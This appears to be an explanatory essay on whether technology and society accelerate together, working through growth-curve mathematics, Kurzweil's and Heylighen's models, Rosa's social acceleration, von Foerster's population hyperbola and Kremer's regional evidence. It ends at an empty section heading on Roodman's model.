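# Do technology and human society accelerate together? The evidence for and against

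## What is claimed when technology and society are said to accelerate together

Accelerating change is the idea that technology improves faster and faster, and that human society changes faster along with it. Writers have proposed versions of it since the nineteenth century. Some use it to describe the past, citing charts of coal output, travel times or computer chips. Others forecast that the acceleration will end in a "singularity", a break after which life no longer resembles anything people know. Economists, historians and AI researchers dispute nearly every part of the idea, and they often argue about different things, because "accelerating change" covers three claims that need different evidence.

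The acceleration claim is that a single quantity, such as the number of calculations a dollar buys, grows at a rising rate. The common-cause claim is that technologies and social systems speed up together because one thing drives them all, or because each drives the others. The singularity claim is that this shared process is heading for a date after which nobody can foresee what will happen.

Ray Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" is the best-known combination of all three, but the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen's *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* explains more clearly how they are linked. Heylighen borrows the designer Buckminster Fuller's term "ephemeralization", which means doing ever more with less. In his account, more efficient tools speed up innovation because they leave people more time and energy for research and make new ideas easier to test and pass on. Institutions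 reduce the conflicts that come with closer contact, and social and technical advances reinforce each other. Heylighen extrapolates a hyperbolic growth model of this process to a singularity around 2040. He concedes that the trends are mostly qualitative and that numbers capture them only partly, which makes the date much less secure than the mechanism.

One of these claims can be true and the next false. Solar panels and gene sequencing could both get cheaper at a rising rate for unrelated reasons, one because factories grew and the other because chemists found a better reaction. A single cause could also drive many technologies and institutions at once without leading to a singularity. Parallel growth is weak evidence for a shared cause, since two rising lines look alike on almost any chart. Matching irregularities would be better evidence, such as several series slowing at once because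 of a war or a slump in research spending.

### Growth rates and families of curves

The growth rate of a quantity is its change per year as a share of its current level. A town of 10,000 people that gains 700 in a year grows at 7 per cent. The doubling time is how long the quantity would take to double at its current growth rate, and is roughly 0.69 divided by that rate. For the town, it is about ten years. Acceleration means a rising growth rate or, equivalently, a shrinking doubling time.

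This is stricter than everyday usage, because steady exponential growth, however fast, does not count as acceleration. If the town keeps growing at 7 per cent a year, then a decade later it gains about 1,400 people a year instead of 700. Its inhabitants may well feel that things are speeding up, but the doubling time has not changed.

Most of the debate concerns five families of curves. Below, x is the level, t is time and e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718.

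| Curve | Formula | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | x = x₀ · e^(gt) | constant at g |
| Hyperbolic | x = C / (D − t)^(1/B) | rises in proportion to x^B; infinite at date D |
| Double exponential | x = x₀ · e^((g₀/k)(e^(kt) − 1)) | g₀ · e^(kt), so it grows exponentially |
| Logistic (S-curve) | x = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))) | r(1 − x/K), so it falls towards zero |
| Piecewise exponential | x = x₀ · e^(g₁t) up to a break date b, then x = x(b) · e^(g₂(t − b)) | jumps from g₁ to g₂ |

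A quantity grows exponentially when its growth rate is fixed, as with compound interest. It grows hyperbolically when its growth rate rises with its level, as in the equation dx/dt = a · x^(1+B), where B, the scale effect, measures how strongly the rate rises. At B = 0 the growth is exponential. At any value above 0 the quantity reaches infinity at a finite date, 1/(B · g₀) years from now, where g₀ is today's growth rate. A quantity now growing at 3 per cent a year would get there in about 33 years with B = 1, and in about 333 years with B = 0.1. This arithmetic underlies Anders Sandberg's remark in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth in current models.

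In double exponential growth, the growth rate itself grows exponentially. The doubling time keeps shrinking, but the level stays finite at every date. Superexponential growth means any growth whose doubling time shrinks, so it includes both double exponential and hyperbolic growth.

A logistic curve starts out almost exponential, slows at a midpoint and levels off at a ceiling, K. Its growth rate falls from the start, though at first too little to notice. At a tenth of the ceiling, the rate is still nine-tenths of its initial value. The yearly gains keep increasing until the midpoint, which is why people living through the lower half of an S-curve can mistake it for acceleration. Piecewise exponential growth runs at one constant rate until a break date and at another afterwards. An economy that grew slowly under farming and faster under industry would follow such a curve, accelerating only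 at the break.

These curves start close together but end up far apart. For example, two quantities might both start at 1. The first doubles every 10 years. The second takes 10 years to double once, 5 years to double again, 2.5 years to double a third time, and so on, with each doubling taking half as long as the last.

| Year | Doubling every 10 years | Doublings of 10, 5, 2.5 years … |
|---|---|---|
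| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.83 | 4 |
| 17.5 | 3.36 | 8 |
| 19 | 3.73 | 20 |
| 20 | 4 | infinite |

Doubling times of 10, 5, 2.5, … years add up to 20 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that period. The smooth curve through these points is 20/(20 − t), a hyperbola with B = 1. During the first ten years, this curve and an exponential that doubles every ten years differ by at most about 6 per cent, which is less than the error in most historical data.

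A quantity can double faster and faster without becoming infinite at any finite date. Suppose the doublings take 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ years and so on, with the nth taking 10/n years. These times add up without limit, so the quantity accelerates for ever but stays finite at every date. Double exponential growth behaves like this in the long run. If each doubling instead took half as long as the last, the times would also begin with 10 and 5, but they would add up to only 20 years, when the quantity would become infinite. Someone who had observed only two doublings could not tell these patterns apart, so they would have some evidence for acceleration but none for a singularity.

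### What a logarithmic axis shows and hides

Equal distances on a logarithmic axis represent equal ratios rather than equal amounts, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth appears as a straight line whose steepness shows the growth rate. The line bends upward if growth accelerates and downward if it nears a ceiling. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) illustrates this with the transistor counts behind Moore's law, which have doubled about every two years for more than half a century and lie along a straight line. That widely reproduced chart therefore shows very fast growth but no acceleration by the definition used here.

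A logarithmic axis makes large differences look small. On a chart 15 centimetres tall that spans a factor of a billion, one doubling takes up half a centimetre. A device can fall short of its trend by half and still seem to sit on the line, and the dots can be thick enough to hide the kind of gentle bend that the argument is about.

Some charts put time on a logarithmic axis too, counted back from a chosen end date. A straight line on these charts means hyperbolic growth, while on the usual chart it means exponential growth. Whether the line is straight depends partly on the end date chosen.

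### Infinity on a curve, and a break in history

"Singularity" has a mathematical and a technological sense. Singularity Weblog's *Seventeen Definitions of the Technological Singularity* includes, among the dictionary meanings, a point where a measured variable reaches an infinite value. This is the mathematical sense, in which a singularity is the date when a fitted curve goes to infinity, as Heinz von Foerster's equation for world population does. Populations and chip speeds cannot be infinite, so the fitted law must fail before that date, but we cannot infer from the date what will replace it.

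A technological singularity is a supposed future period of change too fast to foresee, which most writers attribute to machines more intelligent than people. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) sets out the usual argument that artificial agents will gain the ability to improve their own intelligence, which will then grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude, causing a fundamental discontinuity in human history. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI risk, notes that some versions of this idea stress the rate of acceleration, others the feedback loop of self-improvement, and others the impossibility of knowing what comes afterwards.

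Neither kind of singularity depends on the other. Computing that improved at a steady exponential rate might one day support a machine more intelligent than its designers, without any curve reaching infinity at a finite date. Likewise, researchers can fit a hyperbola to past population without assuming anything about intelligent machines.

Mutual feedback between technology and society does not necessarily lead to a singularity. Let T be the level of technology and S the capacity of society to pay for it and put it to use. If each adds to the other in proportion, so that dT/dt = aS and dS/dt = bT, both settle into exponential growth at the rate √(ab). If instead the growth rate of each is proportional to the level of the other, so that dT/dt = aTS and dS/dt = bTS, both become infinite at a finite date. Technology and society feed each other in both cases, so anyone who argues from the common-cause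 claim to the singularity claim has to show which pair of equations is closer to the truth.

### What there is to measure

There is plenty of data on the technical side. Engineers record performance (calculations per second), price (dollars per terabyte of storage) and capacity (transistors on a chip). Our World in Data reports that the computing capacity of computers doubled every 1.5 years between 1975 and 2009. The same article notes that computer users care about speed and cost rather than the number of transistors in itself.

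The choice of measure can change the result a great deal, as one of Heylighen's examples shows. He estimates that a courier who took a month to deliver a letter of 10,000 bytes transmitted 0.03 bits per second, compared with 3 for the telegraph, 300 for the first computer links of the 1960s and billions for optical fibre, a gain of about 100 billion times in 200 years. But he gives the courier only one letter. A courier carrying a thousand such letters would transmit 30 bits per second, ten times the telegraph's rate. The telegraph's real improvement was a shorter delay, which is a separate measure from volume and has a different history.

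Acceleration is harder to define for society than for technology. Population and economic output are totals that can grow for a long time, and estimates of both reach far back. Most other social measures have built-in limits. Adoption, the share of people or firms that use a technology, cannot exceed 100 per cent. Time use, the hours people spend working, travelling or looking at screens, has to fit into a 24-hour day. Cultural turnover, the speed at which new songs, words or first names displace old ones, has no natural unit. A share with a ceiling cannot keep doubling in less and less time for long, so a claim of social acceleration has to mean something else, for example that each new technology spreads from a tenth of households to half of them in fewer years than the one before.

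Technology and society can accelerate together even if they grow at different rates. A chip measure that doubles every two years and an economy that doubles every twenty-five accelerate together if both doubling times shrink in the same period. Society may also follow technology with a delay. Researchers can measure this delay separately, as the diffusion lag between an invention and its use in a given country or organisation.

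### The idea before computers, and just after

Sandberg's abstract *Models of a Singularity* (2011) traces worries about machine reasoning outpacing human reasoning back to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). The American historian Henry Adams attempted a general law in *A Law of Acceleration* (1904). He measured social progress by the power the world drew from coal, which he estimated had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. That is steady exponential growth, so the acceleration in his law comes from earlier centuries, for which he had no figures and assumed doubling times of 25 or 50 years, remarking that theory "may assume what it likes". For the growth of mind he proposed a "formula of squares", in which each century's force is the square of the previous century's. This gives double exponential growth, though he added that any other formula would do as well. Adams expected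 every American alive in 2000 to control unlimited power, and thought one more generation at this pace would require "a new social mind". He also allowed that the mind, like a vegetable, might reach its limits of growth.

Fuller drew such curves for decades. In *Profile of the Industrial Revolution* he plotted the rate at which people had acquired the 92 chemical elements, a count that cannot exceed 92. His social curve appears in *Accelerating Acceleration*, a lecture on the Buckminster Fuller Institute's site. He counted families as "industrial haves" if they had the equivalent of a hundred "energy slaves", his unit for machine power. By his figures they made up under 1 per cent of humanity in 1900, 4 per cent after the Second World War and 28 per cent in 1951, and he extended the line to 100 per cent in 2000. The war named in the transcript may be a mistake, since it leaves only about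 six years for the rise from 4 to 28 per cent. Even if he meant the First World War, the share doubled about every 11 years before 1951 and would double only about every 27 years afterwards, so the growth rate falls on a curve he presented as accelerating. In *Critical Path*, Fuller also recalls a chart of scientific progress from 1959, from which he wrongly predicted that by 1985 people would be doing something as incredible as sending themselves around the world by radio.

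The word "singularity" enters this discussion through Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) obituary *John von Neumann*. Ulam recalled a conversation with the mathematician about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in "the mode of human life", which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The words are Ulam's, and he does not say which of the two men held the view or how firmly. In mathematics, a function behaves wildly near an essential singularity. A hyperbola going to infinity does not have one, so the phrase was probably a figure of speech and not the result of fitting a curve. Von Neumann (1955) made a more modest claim in *Can We Survive Technology?*, writing that experience shows that even smaller technological changes than those then in prospect transform political and social relationships. In another passage, which organism.earth reproduces,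 he calls the parts of technology and the underlying sciences "so intertwined" that only a halt to all technological progress could hold one of them back. This comes close to the common-cause claim on the technical side, but he gives no date.

### Why AI forecasters argue about it

The dates AI forecasters predict depend on the shape of the curve. If an AI system can complete tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and this length doubles every six months, it will pass 1,000 hours, about half a working year, after ten doublings, or five years. If the first doubling takes six months but each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, ten doublings take about three years and three months, and the formula gives infinity at five years. Forecasters who expect AI systems to take over AI research have a reason to prefer the version with shrinking doubling times, because that is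 the feedback Thorstad describes. Others expect steady doubling to continue, or progress to flatten in an S-curve. After two years, the steady and shrinking forecasts still differ by less than a factor of two, so a test of AI ability that is uncertain by that much cannot distinguish them.

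## The case for a single accelerating process

The case for one accelerating process rests on feedback, in which what people build today helps them build the next thing sooner. Kurzweil sees this feedback working through knowledge and money, Heylighen through shared media and institutions, and the futurist John Smart through miniaturisation. The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa, who does not forecast a singularity, sees it working through people's shortage of time.

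### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argues that each stage of evolution produces more capable methods, which then create the next stage in less time. The first cells took billions of years to appear, he writes, and our species only hundreds of thousands. Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law*, extends the sequence to technology, arguing that evolution created humans, who created technology and now use it to create more. Computers are the clearest example, because engineers design each generation with software that runs on the last. As computing becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on improving computers, which speeds up progress further.

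Kurzweil accepts that any single technique, which he calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve. He argues that when one paradigm nears its limit, another takes over and growth continues. He counts Moore's law as the fifth paradigm of computing, after the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, relay machines, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He expected it to end by 2019 at the latest and three-dimensional circuits to replace it. One technology reaching its limit therefore cannot refute his law, but the law depends on a successor arriving in time. As evidence that one will, he offers the four past changeovers and a list of candidate technologies.

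Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 famous calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy. The points curve upward on a logarithmic axis. He estimates that this number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year around 2000. A shrinking doubling time is the right kind of evidence for acceleration, even if one questions his choice of machines.

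His best-known figure is much weaker. He claims that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. But if yearly progress doubles every ten years, total progress grows only exponentially. He adds that the acceleration is itself speeding up, though the 20,000-year figure doesn't require that. The total is 20,460 years if each decade is credited with the rate reached at its end, but about 14,800 if the rate doubles smoothly. Neither total means much without a unit for progress, which he doesn't supply.

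### How he gets a double exponential

Kurzweil's mathematical model appears in the 2001 essay and, in a cleaner form, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Its two main variables are V, the power of computing in calculations per second per unit of cost, and W, the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers.

He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁W, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, dW/dt = c₂V. Putting the first equation into the second gives

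dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so W = W₀ · e^(c₁c₂t).

Knowledge grows exponentially, at the constant rate c₁c₂, so using tools to build better tools does not by itself produce acceleration.

The acceleration comes from money. Kurzweil lets the resources that people devote to computing, N, grow exponentially too: N = c₃ · e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to resources times computing power, so

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃ · e^(c₄t) · W.

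The growth rate of knowledge is no longer constant. It is c₁c₂c₃ · e^(c₄t), which rises at the same rate as spending, c₄. The solution is the double exponential

W = W₀ · exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)].

If knowledge starts out growing at 20 per cent a year and spending grows at 5 per cent, spending doubles after about 14 years, so knowledge then grows at 40 per cent a year, and after 28 years at 80 per cent. The formula in Kurzweil's 2001 essay simplifies to a constant raised to the power t², so its growth rate rises along a straight line, although he calls it a double exponential. The 2005 derivation does give a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, as in the example.

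The model treats spending (N) as growing on its own. Yet Kurzweil also writes that the growing power of technology makes the economy grow, which would make spending depend on knowledge (W). If N rose in proportion to W, the equation would become dW/dt = kW², and growth would be hyperbolic. Kurzweil knows this equation but rejects it, arguing that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy and that the data match a double exponential. He therefore avoids a mathematical singularity by leaving out technology's effect on the economy, which the common-cause claim needs. A fuller model could include this effect and add diminishing returns, but the shape of the curve would then depend on how strongly returns diminished.

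The fitted numbers raise another difficulty. Kurzweil summarises the twentieth-century data with the formula

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11,

where S is calculations per second for $1,000. This implies a doubling time of about 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000. The growth rate therefore rises by a factor of 3.4 per century, or about 1.2 per cent a year. In his model the growth rate rises exactly as fast as spending, so spending on computing would also have grown by 1.2 per cent a year. He puts that spending at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005. Counting back at 1.2 per cent gives some $280 billion in 1900, when the leading machines were census tabulators. Real spending must have grown far faster, which means that extra money bought much less extra knowledge than the model assumes. The curve may still describe the data well, but the model doesn't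 explain it.

Kurzweil's Singularity is thus technological. He writes that growth rates will stay finite and that progress will only seem infinite to people with today's minds. His dates mark when computing power passes certain thresholds. By his formula, $1,000 buys the computing power of one human brain around 2023 and that of the whole human race around 2049, assuming a brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second. If that estimate is off by a factor of ten, the first date moves by only about three years. He grants that hardware is necessary but not sufficient. In 2001 he thought the most compelling way to get the software was to copy the brain, which robots the size of blood cells would scan from inside by 2030.

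He has kept to his timetable for machine intelligence. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as predicting an AI that can "do everything that any human being can do" by 2029. He also predicts that in 2045 people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI.

### Heylighen on friction and shared media

Heylighen devotes half of his argument to how society keeps up, which Kurzweil says little about. He starts from friction, by which he means any loss of matter, energy or information on the way from cause to effect. A story that passes by word of mouth through a neighbour, an aunt and a hairdresser soon loses its details, while a forwarded email arrives intact. Such losses multiply along a chain, so modest improvements at every step can have a large effect at the end. If each of ten steps passes on half of what it receives, about a thousandth gets through; if each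 passes on nine-tenths, about a third does.

Heylighen compares journey times round the world. Magellan's ships needed more than two years, Jules Verne's travellers 80 days, a plane in 1945 two weeks, and a supersonic plane less than a day. The journey time halved about once a century at first, then about every 30 years, then faster still. This is acceleration, though it rests on only four points, one of them from a novel. It has also stopped. Concorde, the last supersonic airliner, left service in 2003. Heylighen allows for such limits, because feeding, moving and building all need a minimum of energy, but he sees no clear limit to the gains from better information and cooperation.

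But lower friction also lets people's actions reach further, so they get in the way of more people. Heylighen calls this social friction, and argues that trial and error reduces it too. People who obstruct others meet resistance and try something else, and rules that let everyone get on with their business tend to survive. For example, two cars that meet at a narrow crossing can block each other, but a rule of priority lets both through. He counts any agreed system of rules with a means of enforcing it as an institution.

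Institutions can begin without anyone planning them, through a process that biologists who study termites call stigmergy. An animal crossing a field flattens the grass, others follow because it is easier to walk there, and the track becomes a path. Each animal unintentionally helps the next because the effects of its work remain in a shared environment, or medium. Human paths became roads in the same way, and later gained lanes and traffic signs, so the medium now directs the people who use it. On the web, people who link to a useful page raise it in Google's rankings for everyone else, and strangers improve each other's articles on Wikipedia.

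Heylighen attributes the acceleration to stigmergy, in which people leave solutions in a shared medium for others to use and improve. Some solutions improve the medium itself, so later ones spread sooner. This explains why communication and invention might speed up together, but the argument is less convincing about institutions, because it doesn't show that rules will evolve as fast as new kinds of conflict appear. Heylighen's own main example suggests the opposite, since he says that the Internet grew too quickly to develop efficient institutions, which led to confusion, information overload and cybercrime.

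Heylighen borrows a mathematical model in which more people make more inventions and better technology supports more people. It fits world population well until 1962, after which population growth slowed. He argues that the feedback continued in another form. As life became safer, parents had fewer children and invested more in each, so health, education and IQ scores kept rising. Better-educated people invent more, and their inventions pay for more education. The hyperbolic growth of population may therefore have "simply shifted" to a growth in human potential.

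The move is plausible, since one trained engineer may add more to technology than several untrained labourers. But it swaps the variable with the best data for one that, as he admits, is hard to quantify. Years of schooling, like most social measures, have an upper limit. Heylighen suggests looking at productivity instead, which at least makes the theory testable.

Heylighen's date for a singularity, around 2040 give or take a decade or two, summarises four estimates:

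- 2005 to 2030, from Vernor Vinge's reading of the growth of machine intelligence;
- 2026, from von Foerster's population curve;
- 2045, from Kurzweil's technological trends;
- 2052, give or take ten years, from Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette's curves for population, the economy and financial markets.

Heylighen distrusts the number because he has little confidence in extrapolating through such a radical change. The 2026 estimate is also doubtful because it comes from a law that, by his own account, broke down in 1962. Kurzweil's 2045 is when machine intelligence reaches a certain level on a curve that never becomes infinite, so it refers to a different event. The rough agreement between the four dates therefore adds little support to any of them.

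Heylighen expects a "global brain", in which people and computers linked by the web function as a single higher-level system, much as cells once combined into animals.

### Smart's universal process

John Smart's version has the widest scope and the least evidence. He leads the Acceleration Studies Foundation, a nonprofit founded in 2003, which describes acceleration as a process that began soon after the Big Bang and probably occurs on every planet with intelligent life. The foundation holds that the most complex systems keep changing faster because they move "inward": they pack their activity into less space ("densification") and replace physical action with information and simulation ("dematerialisation"). It expects advanced civilisations to keep shrinking this way rather than spread among the stars.

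In Smart's view, people discover the accelerating process as much as they create it, and they can guide it without fully controlling it. This reverses the usual view that human inventiveness drives the acceleration. The foundation acknowledges that science "has yet to validate" the processes behind the acceleration.

The Acceleration Studies Foundation's *Why is Accelerating Change Important?* (2004) gives two historical examples: the railway of 1869 cut the journey across the United States from six months to six days, and the assembly line cut the time to build a Model T from several days to 90 minutes. Both changes had large effects on society, but each is a single jump in a different quantity, so together they are not evidence of a rising growth rate. The page also includes the question of how best to "define, benchmark and measure" accelerating change, but gives no answer.

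### Rosa's circle

Rosa, a social theorist, asks why people with so many time-saving machines feel short of time. In *What Is Social Acceleration?*, Rosa (2013) distinguishes three kinds of acceleration that other writers treat as one. Technical acceleration is the deliberate speeding up of transport, communication and production. The acceleration of social change means jobs, family arrangements, fashions and political loyalties turn over more quickly. The acceleration of the pace of life means people fit more activities into a day by hurrying, skipping breaks or doing several things at once.

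He uses "acceleration" to mean any increase in quantity per unit of time. A train that replaces a coach counts, even if no faster train ever follows. His findings therefore have to be reinterpreted before they can be used as evidence about doubling times.

On its own, faster technology should slow life down. If a car travels twice as fast as before and its owner makes the same trips, travelling takes half the time. If the owner drives three times as far, it takes 50% longer than before. Time becomes scarce only when the amount people do grows faster than the speed at which they can do it. Rosa therefore concludes that there is "no direct logical or causal connection" between his three kinds of acceleration. Something else must connect them, which in his theory is modern society.

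New technology changes how people work and deal with one another. As these arrangements change more often, people have to do more to keep up and run short of time, so they look for faster tools, and the cycle starts again. *Hartmut Rosa, High-Speed Society* describes the links as mutual causal reinforcement. Carrigan (2014), in *Social Acceleration*, explains that outside forces, which Rosa calls motors, start the cycle and push it forward unevenly. One is capitalist competition, in which a firm has to grow and innovate just to keep its place. Zantvoort also mentions military competition.

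To measure social change, Rosa, the leading theorist of social acceleration, borrows the idea of a "contraction of the present" from the philosopher Hermann Lübbe. The present, in this sense, is the period during which experience remains a good guide to what to expect. It contracts if a trade learned at 20 is out of date by 40 for one generation and by 30 for a later one. Rosa cites the popular figures that radio took 38 years to reach 50 million listeners, television 13 years to reach as many viewers, and the Internet barely four to reach as many connections. But he concedes that they are not proof, because sociologists do not agree on what social change is or which innovations count.

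His account differs from Kurzweil's and Heylighen's in both history and mathematics. In the Ouishare interview *We Have Become Too Fast for Nature*, he places the start in the eighteenth century and describes waves that came with late nineteenth-century industrialisation, the assembly line, and then the 1990s, when the Internet, the fall of the Berlin Wall and market deregulation came together. He gives no growth law or date, and intelligent machines play no special part in his account.

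Rosa also gives much more attention to things that slow society down. Some processes have natural limits, such as recovery from illness. Others become congested, as city traffic does when more people drive. Most important for his argument, modern economies grew fast partly because stable law and regular working hours made it sensible to invest for decades. Rosa suspects that acceleration is now weakening these supports, in which case it could undermine itself, a possibility that Kurzweil's equations don't include.

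### What each account puts at risk

All four accounts make claims that evidence could count against, but they have measured only parts of the process they describe.

| Account | A prediction that could fail | Links with measurements | Links that rest on argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | The doubling time of calculations per dollar keeps shrinking, from about 14 months in 2000 to between 10 and 11 months in 2026 | Computing power per dollar | Spending as the cause of the acceleration; a new paradigm arriving in time; the step from hardware to intelligence |
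| Heylighen | Productivity growth kept rising after 1962, although population growth slowed | Speeds of travel and data transmission; population until 1962 | Institutions keeping pace with conflict; the shift to human potential |
| Acceleration Studies Foundation | Performance improves fastest in technologies that miniaturise and replace physical action fastest | Performance of individual technologies | A common process behind them, at work since the early universe |
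| Rosa | People are more pressed for time where their activities outgrow their gains in speed; jobs and relationships last for ever shorter periods | Speeds of transport and communication; some uses of time | Each link of the circle, and the motors behind it |

Heylighen's prediction is the most open to refutation, because economists have long series on productivity and a hyperbola is hard to reconcile with a lasting slowdown. Kurzweil's is the most precise. The foundation's prediction is testable only if someone ranks technologies by how fast they miniaturise before looking at how fast they improved. Otherwise it is easy to find miniaturisation wherever progress was quick. Rosa's claim about time can be checked against diaries in which people record their days, but these would test only his explanation of hurry and not the rest of the circle.

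Society's effect on technology is the least measured part of the proposed feedback loop. Kurzweil assumes that spending speeds up invention, Heylighen that institutions do, and Rosa that a shortage of time creates demand for faster tools. To test any of these assumptions, researchers would need cases in which society changed for reasons unrelated to the technology, such as a war or a new law, and would then have to check whether the technology began to improve at a different rate.

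## The case from population and world output

Population has the longest record of any part of society that might affect technology. In the model that Heylighen borrowed, more people produce more inventions, which in turn support a larger population, so growth speeds up as numbers rise. This gives the common-cause claim a specific mechanism, which researchers can test against population estimates that go back thousands of years, although the early estimates are very rough.

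### More people, more ideas

Any number of people can use the same idea at once, whereas only one person at a time can use a drill bit. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, an essay for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Roodman (2020) treats this property as central to the long-term speed-up, because a single discovery can raise productivity worldwide. In the technical paper behind the essay, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) finds an early version of the argument in the work of the economist Simon Kuznets, who pointed out in 1960 that a larger population contains more geniuses.

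The Russian scholar Andrey Korotayev reduces the argument to two equations. Let N be population and T the level of technology. In the first, population stays close to the limit that technology allows:

N = bT.

In the second, technology grows in proportion both to the number of people who might improve it and to the technology they already have:

dT/dt = cNT.

Since N is always b times T, it grows b times as fast:

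dN/dt = b · dT/dt = bcNT = cN · (bT) = cN².

The growth rate of population is therefore cN, which is proportional to population. This is hyperbolic growth with a scale effect of B = 1, and the solution is N = 1/(c(D − t)), where D is the date of infinity. If 1/c is 180 billion, for example, a population of one billion is 180 years from D, a population of two billion is 90 years from it, and a population of four billion is 45.

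The second equation assumes that inventing gets no harder as technology advances. If it gets harder, so that dT/dt = cN · T^φ with φ below 1, the same substitution makes the growth rate of population proportional to N^φ. As long as φ is above zero, population still accelerates towards infinity at a finite date, but less steeply.

The first equation matters more. It assumes that improvements in technology only increase the population and never make people richer. If population stopped growing while technology still followed the second equation, technology would grow exponentially at the constant rate cN. If population fell, its growth would slow. The model therefore predicts acceleration only while better technology keeps increasing the population.

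### The date of infinity that came and went

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, published the most famous version of this law. The three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. They observed that fruit flies in a bottle compete for food, so their growth slows as the bottle fills. People can communicate and form coalitions, in effect playing as one team against nature, so a larger population might grow faster. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted

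N = 179 billion / (D − t)^0.99,

which corresponds to a B of about 1.01. The best-fitting D was late 2026, give or take 5.5 years, and they named Friday 13 November. On average the estimates lay about 7 per cent from the curve.

The paper was partly a joke. It noted that, by its formula, the first human being lived 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed, and that our great-great-grandchildren would be squeezed to death rather than starve. But the forecast did well for decades. The table compares the formula with the dates at which world population passed each billion, as listed in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001). The growth rates are yearly averages since the previous row.

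| Year | Population (billions) | Formula (billions) | Growth rate | Formula's growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 2 | 1.9 | | |
| 1960 | 3 | 2.8 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 1974 | 4 | 3.6 | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 1987 | 5 | 4.7 | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| 1999 | 6 | 6.8 | 1.5% | 3.0% |

In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* entitled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The population was larger than the formula predicted, but its growth rate had already fallen well below the formula's. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), population fell behind the formula in about 1993. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, it was still slightly ahead in 1994. Anyone who tracked only population size would have noticed the break about 25 years after the growth rate peaked.

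Roodman puts the peak in population growth at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968, while the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen puts it in the early 1960s. In *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, a report by the Slovenian news site 24ur, Cohen says that von Foerster's picture was correct but immediately stopped being so. The report puts world population at about 8.3 billion, whereas the formula gives 18 billion for November 2016 and 179 billion for November 2025.

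The date passed, as UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) reported. The article mistakenly calls the model exponential.

The first of Korotayev's equations failed. Food production and medicine continued to improve while families got smaller, partly because of contraception and city life. Roodman cites United Nations figures showing that the average woman had 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. The UN now expects population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084, according to Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026). So population, the longest and simplest series in this debate, no longer follows a hyperbola.

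More recent fits to population put the date later. Johansen and Sornette's plain hyperbola, fitted to data up to 1998, goes to infinity in 2078. Roodman's fit, with data up to 2019, gives a median of 2175. The methods differ, but if a hyperbola is fitted to growth that has stopped accelerating, one would expect the date to move later by more years than have passed between fits.

Johansen and Sornette reach their preferred date, about 2052, by adding oscillations that get shorter as the date approaches. They report that population and economic output then point to the same time. But their data constrain the date poorly, since the curve also captured the recent acceleration of population when they fixed the date at 2030, 2040 or 2050. They read the singularity as a sign of an abrupt change of regime, and the slowdown since 1970 as evidence that the change has begun. This makes the theory hard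 to refute, because both faster growth along the hyperbola and slower growth would count as evidence for it.

### Kremer's separated regions

The economist Michael Kremer gave the argument its standard form in 1993. He assumed that income per person stayed near subsistence for most of history, so population could stand in for technology. He assembled a population series going back a million years and examined how the growth rate in each interval depended on the population at its start. Roodman reports that Kremer, using data up to 1960, estimated B at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11. Another of Kremer's regressions gave 1.03, close to the value in Korotayev's equations.

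Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. If more people produce more ideas, the regions that began with more people should have had more advanced technology by the time European ships reconnected them around 1500. The regions followed this pattern. Eurasia and Africa together had the most advanced technology and the densest population. The Americas came next, with farming and cities, followed by Australia, where people lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians had simpler tools than mainland Australians. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the mainland, had died out.

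Population and technology rise together, so it is often hard to tell which is driving the other. This comparison addresses that problem because the sea determined which regions could learn from each other, regardless of their technology or population growth. The five regions would fall into the predicted order by chance only 1 time in 120.

But a larger landmass also has more wild plants and animals that people might domesticate, so farming could have started earlier there even if each region had begun with the same number of people. Geography also affects how far ideas travel. Roodman mentions Jared Diamond's argument that Africa's north–south shape created ecological barriers to the spread of new crops and methods. The comparison is good evidence that isolation and small numbers hold technology back. It provides little evidence on whether growth rises smoothly with population, because it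 ranks the regions at one date and does not trace how their growth rates changed.

### Roodman's model of world output

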